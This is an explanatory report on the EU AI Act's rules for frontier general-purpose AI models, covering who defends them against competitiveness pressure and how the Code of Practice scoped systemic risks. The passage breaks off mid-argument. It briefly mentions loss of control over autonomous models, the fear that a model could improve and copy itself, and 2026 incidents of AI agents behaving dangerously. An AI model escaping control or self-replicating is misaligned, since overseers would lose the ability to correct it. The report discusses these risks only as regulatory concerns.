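# The defence of the EU's frontier AI rules against the push for competitiveness

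## What are the EU's frontier AI rules, and why did they come under pressure?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. Most of the Act covers particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. A smaller part covers the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, whatever people use them for. It requires the companies that develop these models to look for risks of large-scale harm and reduce them. The frontier rules are these duties, the European Commission's powers to enforce them, and the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice.

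The Act had economic aims from the start. Article 1 aims both to improve the internal market and increase the uptake of trustworthy AI, and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (Council of the EU, 2024). The European Commission also justifies the law on market grounds, arguing that people and firms that do not trust AI adopt it more slowly, and that separate national laws would have split the single market. When European politics turned towards competitiveness in 2024, critics and defenders of the Act were therefore arguing about a law that was already meant to bring economic benefits.

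### Two regimes in one law

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained core, which needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

The duties for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers a few practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, and the third covers systems such as chatbots, for which the main duty is to disclose that they are artificial. The fourth covers everything else and carries no obligations. When it drafted the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of systems would fall into this last group.

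An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an independent check under EU product law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, in areas such as education, employment, credit and policing. The provider, the company that develops the system and places it on the market, must manage the system's risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

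The Act defines general-purpose AI models as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models with systemic risk must also meet the heavier duties in the frontier rules.

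The two regimes also apply on different schedules. In July 2026 the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, widened the gap between them by postponing the high-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The use of the system | The capabilities of the model |
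| Who carries most of them | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Who supervises | Mostly national authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| When the duties apply | From 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, from 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum fine for a large company | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

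One product can fall under both the high-risk regime and the frontier rules. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an AI agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates both the agent and the model, and often a different company is responsible for each. Suppose a Dutch start-up sells hiring software that runs on an American developer's most advanced model. If the software unfairly rejects older applicants, the start-up has to answer for it under the high-risk regime. If the model can help somebody plan a biological attack, the American developer has to answer for that under the frontier rules.

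The AI Act's "high-risk" and "systemic risk" categories belong to separate regimes, though they sound like levels on one scale. A model with systemic risk may power a harmless writing aid, and a simple CV filter can be high-risk even if it contains no general-purpose model. A call to "pause the AI Act" may therefore refer to either regime or both.

### What the frontier rules require

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard rises as those models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain,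 from the model into the products built on it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Under Article 51, a model falls into the class if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The AI Omnibus did not change this threshold, as the Commission's *Article 51* page shows, but the Commission describes it as under review.

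A provider whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the classification stands. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, who knows most about the model.

Article 55 then adds four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour.
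- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release and use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.
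- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack, to an "adequate" level.

The list of obligations in Article 55 takes up less than a page, and its key terms are open to interpretation. It does not specify how much risk is too much, how many tests are enough or what level of security is adequate. Its coverage of development is also in tension with Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

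The Code of Practice fills in that detail. The Act required the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code, with model providers invited to take part and researchers, civil society and downstream companies supporting the work. The Code was published in July 2025 and has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose AI models, while the chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, and other providers must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives providers a further incentive to sign. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according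 to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. It can send a provider a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, with fines for false or incomplete replies. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, and the Commission can ask for access to the model and its source code for that purpose. It can then ask the provider to mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and a provider that refuses faces a fine.

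Providers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still regards the dialogues as its first tool and keeps the formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. The Act as adopted gave providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

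### How the EU makes and amends a law

A law such as the AI Act begins with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states. Each can amend it. In Parliament, one MEP, the rapporteur, leads the work on the text, and each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to follow that work and negotiate on its behalf. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission's in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on a common text. Parliament and the Council must then both approve it.

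The AI Act took more than three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council agreed its position in December 2022, Parliament agreed its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal deal that December. Parliament formally approved the Act in March 2024, and the Council followed in May.

Amending an EU law requires the same procedure as passing one, but the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took about eight months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision on 29 June, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July as the day the Omnibus took effect. The EU moved quickly because most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started to apply on 2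 August.

The frontier rules can be weakened or strengthened in some ways without a new law, and so without a vote on Article 55. The Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold by a delegated act, which the Commission drafts alone and which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The content of the Code and how strictly the AI Office enforces the rules can also change without the full legislative procedure.

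### The competitiveness turn

Less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report, requested by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, on the future of European competitiveness. Much of it concerned investment. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), Draghi wanted the EU to build up its connectivity, computing infrastructure and electronics industry, and also to simplify its rules.

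Draghi counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states, in a passage that Patrick Collison quotes in *Draghi on Europe*. He objected most to the precautionary approach, in which the law dictates business practices in advance to avert harm that may never come. His example was the AI Act, specifically its extra requirements for general-purpose AI models above a threshold of computing power. These are the frontier rules, and Draghi had singled them out in the most influential document of the push for competitiveness. He went further in remarks reported by ANSA (2024), saying of the EU's privacy and AI legislation, "we are killing our companies".

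His figures show how many rules and regulators there are, but not what any one law costs, and most of those 270 regulators have no part in supervising frontier models, which is the Commission's job. The broader case for simplification is that Europe needs growth to pay for its welfare states and defence, and its digital sector is too small to supply it. *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, blames this first on a lack of investment, and then on digital regulation that holds back the use of new technology and with it productivity. Every additional law also brings fixed costs, which large companies can absorb more easily than small ones. More than half of Europe's small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge, according to Lawfare's account of Draghi's argument.

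*Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, argues that regulators who plan for the worst outcome also prevent some of the best outcomes, and that nobody counts the inventions lost this way. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, observes that American regulators tend to step in only after evidence of harm. A European founder can therefore face obligations before selling anything, while an American competitor learns from the market first.

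Even the European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a funders' briefing written to rally support for the existing protections, accepts that there is a legitimate case that EU technology rules are complex, overlapping and hard to comply with.

The complaints about overlapping laws, scattered regulators and overburdened small firms apply far more to the high-risk regime than to the frontier rules, which fall on the few developers able to train the most capable models. The objection to precaution does apply to the frontier rules, because Article 55 requires developers to look for possible harms before they happen. Waiting for evidence is a reasonable policy for a faulty shopping assistant but a poor one for a model that could help someone release a pathogen, so whether this precaution is a defect depends on the harm.

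The Commission quickly took up Draghi's agenda. In its Competitiveness Compass of January 2025, a plan for the years to 2029, it set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. Such targets apply across all EU law, so they create pressure to find savings in every recent statute, including the AI Act, whatever the merits of its individual parts.

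The Paris AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 showed the change of mood. It was the third in a series that began in 2023 with a British-hosted meeting at Bletchley Park about catastrophic risk. In Paris, the discussion was mostly about investment and adoption, and von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and he criticised the EU's digital rules in particular. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. That same week, the Commission said it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI.

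Pressure from Washington continued after the summit. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and digital market rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. He did not single out the frontier AI rules, but most of the developers they cover are American. The European AI & Society Fund, which is campaigning against the Commission's simplification proposals, attributes them to an aggressive American stance against regulation, the EU's own push for competitiveness and lobbying by the technology industry. Draghi had delivered his report two months before the American election, which is some reason not to rank American pressure first among these causes.

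European businesses added to the pressure, with more than 40 chief executives calling for a pause. Draghi joined them in a speech in September 2025, a year after his report. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, he asked the EU to halt the provisions on high-risk systems until it understood their drawbacks. His call for a pause did not cover the frontier rules, which he had cited as an example of overregulation a year earlier and which had begun to apply in August. In November the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus.

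## Who defends the frontier rules, and where do they disagree?

The law the Commission proposed in April 2021 contained no frontier rules. They were added in 2023, after a year of argument that brought together MEPs, academic researchers, rights groups and AI safety organisations. Many of them have defended the rules since the EU shifted its focus to competitiveness, but they never formed a single campaign, and they disagree about which dangers matter most.

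### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's proposal attached its heavier duties to sensitive uses of AI, so the developer of a model with no particular use had almost nothing to comply with. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argued for closing this gap. Kak directs the AI Now Institute, an American institute that studies the social effects of AI. The institute says more than 50 people and organisations supported the brief.

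They argue that the harm arises in the model itself, which can produce hate speech against minorities, or repeat phone numbers and medical documents from its training data, whatever product it ends up in. The companies that build on the model usually cannot inspect that data, so they cannot correct the fault. Gebru and colleagues also attacked a clause in the Council's draft that freed developers from their duties if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses. A large developer could have used a line of small print to pass its responsibility to much smaller customers.

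Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Twelve MEPs working on the Act replied on 17 April, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they distanced themselves from the institute's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that the technology was moving fast enough to need political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the usual term at the time for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

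Parliament put such rules into its position in June 2023, and business leaders objected within weeks. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* warned that heavy obligations on foundation models "regardless of their use cases" would drive companies and investors out of Europe. Its signatories included the chief executives of Siemens, Renault and Carrefour, the chairman of Airbus, the three founders of the French developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun and the Mistral founders worked for developers that would have to meet those obligations, while most of the other signatories ran companies that would buy AI from such developers.

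The business leaders accepted that developers should test new models for safety before release. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the detail to an expert EU body that could adapt it quickly. The final Act is closer to this than the tone of their letter suggests, because Article 55 leaves much of the detail to the Code of Practice and the AI Office. But the Act's duties legally bind developers regardless of how their models are used, which the signatories opposed.

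That question nearly caused the Act to fail in November. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, wanted stricter duties for the most powerful models only. France, Germany and Italy refused. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes the counter-proposal they circulated on 18 November. The three governments argued that the risks lie in how AI is applied, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would follow a code of conduct, publish data sheets on their models and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, attributes the reversal to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. An unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that the counter-proposal was "a declaration of war".

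Researchers replied within days. In AI4People's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientists Virginia Dignum and Raja Chatila, and others told the three leaders that companies which write their own rules may put profit before public safety. They also argued that under self-regulation, a company that spends money on a serious code loses ground to one that takes risks, and that a patchwork of standards makes compliance more expensive for companies and supervision harder for the regulator. In a letter that Bareis quotes, other experts told the German government on 28 November that a weakened or failed Act would be "a historic failure". Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments to stop delaying the talks.

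AI safety organisations fought the same proposal. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, objected in *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* that the rules would then fall on everyday applications and smaller businesses, while a handful of large developers regulated themselves. Control AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a YouGov poll during the talks. *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023) reports that more than 80% of the 1,000 respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain wanted developers to be legally liable for damage. The poll is weak evidence of how much voters cared, because people readily agree that others should pay for damage.

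The point about smaller businesses united this unlikely coalition. Bareis, who worried about discrimination and the power of large technology companies, made it in almost the same terms as the Centre for Future Generations. The European Digital SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), also wanted foundation models regulated, and its members had an obvious interest in their suppliers bearing the costs. The three governments were right that many harms depend on use, as when a company sorts job applications unfairly. But their argument fails when the downstream company cannot see or repair the fault, and it fails completely when a criminal uses the model directly, because then there is no downstream company to regulate.

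By 27 November Parliament's negotiators were ready to accept a code of conduct if binding duties backed it. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that they wanted basic obligations for all developers, and binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The Commission offered a compromise that replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and required documentation and official monitoring of the most powerful ones. Fortune (2023) called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands.

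The December 2023 agreement nevertheless followed Parliament's outline and included the stricter rules for models with systemic risk that ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) describes. The three governments got a code, but one backed by binding duties. Those duties, set out in Article 55, cover evaluation and cybersecurity but not the environmental rules that Parliament had wanted.

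### The MEPs who negotiated the Act

The negotiators want to protect the bargain they struck in 2023 and Parliament's influence over how the Commission carries it out. In July 2024, according to ANSA, a group of MEPs complained that the Commission planned to begin work on the Code of Practice with model providers alone, which they thought would let dominant companies define the rules on their own terms. The group included Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the Act's two rapporteurs. Legislators are naturally attached to their own law, and they also have an institutional reason for concern, because Parliament votes on the Act but not on the Code.

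Defenders and critics of the rules have never divided along party lines. The twelve MEPs who asked for foundation-model rules in April 2023 came from five political groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. The twelve included Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal. Their groups usually worry more about the burden of regulation than Benifei's does, so their signatures are better evidence of broad agreement than his.

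Supporters of the frontier rules can also support simplification, as Michael McNamara does. McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, has led Parliament's monitoring group on the Act with Benifei since 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*). The two welcomed the Code of Practice in July 2025 as "a necessary first layer of protection" (Agence Europe, *AI Code of Practice*). Yet McNamara had earlier called the Act "very far from perfect" and a delay "acceptable", when the Commission was considering pausing some duties on general-purpose models because the Code was late (IAPP, *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*).

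In January 2026 McNamara became one of Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Omnibus. The other was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). In a statement carried by the Nenagh Guardian, McNamara described his task as making the Act simpler to apply "without weakening the Act's core safeguards". His record fits that description, since he was willing to give companies more time but defended the Code that spells out what the frontier rules require. An organisation that opposes any reopening of the Act would still see that record as a concession.

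The Act's other rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, left Parliament in 2024 for the staff of Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president for industrial strategy. European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* lists him as Séjourné's diplomatic adviser. He still speaks about AI in public, and he told a young audience to view it with optimism but also with clear rules, as Burcă reports in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*, a position almost anyone in the dispute could share. Because he works for the Commission, which proposed the AI Omnibus, he can hardly lead a campaign against the proposal, whatever he thinks of the details.

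### Researchers, rights groups and safety organisations

Academic researchers have no common position. Floridi and his co-signatories wanted public law in place of self-regulation. They also had a stake in the Act, since they say AI4People's own ethical framework guided the Commission's early work on AI. The co-signatories included a director at the consultancy Deloitte and a former lobbyist for the trade association Digital Europe. On the other side, the law professor Philipp Hacker and the head of Germany's national AI research centre, Antonio Krüger, signed the business letter. Heise's *Top researchers on the AI Act* reports that a further group of researchers supported regulation in principle but warned against overregulating open-source AI.

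Rights and consumer organisations want to protect the people on whom companies and governments use AI. The main ones are European Digital Rights (EDRi, a network of digital rights groups), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and BEUC, the European federation of consumer associations. They treat the frontier rules as one part of a wider system of safeguards. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI*, written with researchers at the University of Amsterdam in 2023, examined the power of large developers and who answers for their models. When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, told Euronews (2025) that it was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". In *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), EDRi urged Parliament and the Council to reject the final compromise.

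These groups rely partly on philanthropy to sustain a long legislative fight, which is why the European AI & Society Fund addressed its 2026 briefing to other funders. Their opponents spend much more. Bareis cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which put the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at more than €97 million a year in 2021. That sum covers every digital law, so it is a poor measure of what companies spent against the frontier rules.

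AI safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, The Future Society and Pour Demain, want to protect the duties to test the most capable models and prevent catastrophe. They care more about the frontier rules than about any other part of the Act, and much of their work is technical. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* notes that Eliška Andrš, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, wrote an overview of the Commission's powers to enforce the rules against model providers. A delay to the rules on hiring software would barely affect this work but would be a serious defeat for EDRi.

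### Which dangers come first

The two camps had different harms in mind from the beginning. The AI Now brief covers hate speech, bias, privacy and surveillance, but not weapons or loss of control. A month later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed it.

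The Act's definition of systemic risk covers both, so neither camp had to give up its priorities to support the text. But it leaves out harm from simpler systems, which is one reason rights groups have worked so hard to defend the high-risk regime. The question of emphasis returned with the Code. In March 2025, seven of the Act's negotiators protested that a draft made it voluntary to assess several risks to rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

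The disagreement became public over a remark by Ursula von der Leyen. At the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025, she said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this "already next year". In an open letter of 10 November 2025, 73 scientists asked her to retract the claim (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights organisation, published the letter, and the accompanying statement, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, quotes her remark.

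The signatories worked in fields from computer science and cognitive science to sociology. They objected first to the Commission's evidence, which came from the chief executives of OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. All three companies profit when investors and governments believe that a leap in AI is near. The scientists also complained that talk of such a leap draws attention away from harms people already suffer, including discrimination, privacy violations and environmental damage. A Commission spokesperson made a weaker claim than von der Leyen had, telling RTÉ that progress had been faster than older forecasts but that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

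A week later, two signatories, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin, explained in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) what they feared would follow from the Commission's belief. They listed an "AI first" policy for organisations, a Commission chatbot project estimated to cost €7 million, and plans to triple data-centre capacity, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. They criticised public spending and the promotion of AI, but did not ask the EU to relax its duties on developers.

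Safety researchers take such forecasts more seriously and draw the opposite conclusion from them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement against the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* treats the statement as a sign of how divided the field has become. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the underlying fear that a model could learn to program and act on its own, and then improve and copy itself. The article relies partly on tests of existing models and partly on the declared goals of laboratories such as Google DeepMind. The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen would distrust those goals as evidence, because they come from companies with a product to sell.

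They have a point about the evidence, but a company's interest in a forecast is a reason to check it, not proof that it is false. The frontier rules also don't depend on whether the forecast is right. The Act defines its most capable models by comparing them with other models, not with human reasoning, and a model can help an attacker find a flaw in a hospital's software without thinking like a person. Article 55 also requires testing that could replace executives' promises with evidence. People who regard "superintelligence" as marketing and people who fear it can therefore both defend the frontier rules on the grounds that developers should not be the only judges of their own products.

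The conflict is harder to resolve when it concerns attention and money. A regulator has a limited number of specialists, and those examining whether a model can help with a biological attack are not available to study how it treats minorities. Safety organisations can argue that a catastrophe may be irreversible and that few other laws address it. Rights groups can reply that discrimination is already happening, while the worst scenarios remain uncertain. Better tests could settle part of this dispute, but they can't determine how much weight to give a rare catastrophe relative to widespread discrimination.

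The 2026 incidents in which AI agents behaved dangerously made the safety organisations' concerns more urgent, but their clearest effect on European politics has been renewed interest in liability. In October, Jahangir (2026) spoke to Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, and to Benifei for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about who should answer for harm, including harm during testing and before release. Both camps had wanted to hold developers responsible since 2023, when the AI Now brief attacked legal disclaimers and Control AI asked the public about liability.

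There is less evidence that the incidents changed anyone's priorities. In a plenary debate on global AI governance in October 2026, Christian Vigenin, who represented the Social Democrats on the AI Omnibus, spoke mainly about personal data and the privileges of technology companies, according to Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*. Like the safety organisations, he wanted Europe to stand by its rules and implement them, but his reasons were the ones rights groups had given since 2023.

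## Did the Code of Practice narrow what the law requires?

Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but names none, so the Code of Practice had to name them despite disagreement over which dangers matter most. In March 2025 its drafters moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy out of the group that every signatory must assess. Several of the Act's negotiators accused the drafters of rewriting the law.

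### Who wrote the Code, and what is in it

Thirteen independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office selected the experts, and nine of them wrote the safety chapter. The nine included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP.

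Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The process was far more open than MEPs had feared in July 2024, when the Commission planned to begin with model providers alone, but the experts still held separate workshops for providers.

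In the chapters on transparency and copyright, signatories promise to document their models on a standard form and, for example, to respect websites' machine-readable refusals to let developers train on their content. The safety chapter is much longer. It turns the few duties in Article 55 into a procedure, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*:

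1. The provider writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage systemic risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of a particular model and describes scenarios in which each could cause harm.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and gathering other evidence, such as research and records of past incidents.
4. It compares the results with limits it has set in the Framework and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
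5. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The provider must complete this procedure before it puts the model on the market, and must run lighter tests during development. The provider sets the limits itself but has to justify them. The third draft gives the example of a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. A provider would need very strong protection against theft of the model before the model reached that point, and the drafters noted that such protection did not yet exist.

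The Code's later steps depend on which risks a provider identifies. If a provider does not identify discrimination as a systemic risk of its model, it writes no scenario for discrimination, runs no test and sets no limit. An appendix to a voluntary document could therefore lead to a constitutional argument.

### What the third draft changed

The early drafts of the Code treated harm to democracy and equality as a systemic risk. According to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, companies were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk under the first draft. The second draft replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination.

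In the third draft, the experts named four risks that every signatory had to assess:

- cyber offence, such as automated attacks on critical infrastructure
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale
- loss of control over models that act autonomously

The experts put other risks in a separate list "for potential consideration". This list included risks to free expression, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The experts said they had focused the mandatory list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious, but thought that the rest of the AI Act, data protection law and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) dealt with them better.

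The second list was less optional than its title suggests. Under Measure II.3.1 of the draft, a provider also had to select any other systemic risk that it could reasonably foresee and that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But in a note on the same list, the experts referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The note was only commentary on the operative text, but a company could use it to support a less demanding reading of the measure.

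A provider that did select discrimination would also have faced lighter duties. For the four named risks alone, the draft required measurable risk limits and asked providers to do their best to track the danger with numbers. But its definition of harmful manipulation included large-scale fraud and the exploitation of people because of protected characteristics, so some threats to rights stayed on the mandatory list.

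The experts also relaxed other parts of the Code. They dropped a fixed six-month cycle for re-evaluating models and gave providers until November 2025 to find outside assessors. They tightened some parts, for example by making providers keep incident records for 36 months, up from 12. Slaughter and May noted that industry bodies still complained about copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments.

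### The negotiators' legal argument

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Five were sitting MEPs: Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Svenja Hahn, Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky. Deirdre Clune and Petar Vitanov were former MEPs, and Carme Artigas had led the talks for the Council as a Spanish minister. Some reports give the number of MEPs as seven, probably because they include the two former members.

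The eight negotiators wrote that the draft made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to rights and democracy, and that they had never intended this. Measure II.3.1 shows that "entirely" was an exaggeration. The negotiators' recollection of their intent is useful evidence of the political bargain, but judges interpret a law mainly from its wording, context and purpose, and a letter written a year after Parliament's vote cannot settle its meaning. Their case therefore depends on their three legal arguments.

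They argued first from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which mentions negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, as well as on health and security. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of systemic risk that include harm to democratic processes, discriminatory content and harmful bias. Together, these passages show that harm to rights can be a systemic risk.

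But they do not show that every large harm to rights is a systemic risk. The same definition first requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those of the most advanced models. The negotiators left those words out when they quoted the definition. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot remove a condition in the article.

On the experts' reading of the condition, a model that marks down job applications from women does serious harm, but this is not a systemic risk because much weaker models can do the same. If only the best models can hold millions of persuasive conversations with voters before an election, that risk qualifies, and the Code already covers it as harmful manipulation. The dispute was over harms that weaker models can also cause, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and abusive images.

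"Specific to" might also have a looser meaning than the experts gave it, under which a risk can be specific to advanced capabilities even if a cruder version of it existed before. For example, an employer may trust a very capable model with decisions that it would never have left to a weaker one, and discrimination then spreads because of that capability.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, wanted the law to cover more harms. They describe how one biased model beneath hundreds of products could distort hiring and lending at the same time, and they see no good reason to call such harm systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They conclude that the Act does limit the term in this way, and they propose changing the law. Their reading is informative because they agree with the experts about what the Act says even though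 they share the negotiators' view of what it should cover.

The negotiators next argued that the draft confused the test for whether a model belongs in the regulated class with the test for which risks its provider must assess. In their view, capabilities matter only for the first test, and once a model is in the class, its provider must assess all systemic risks, as the largest online platforms must under the Digital Services Act.

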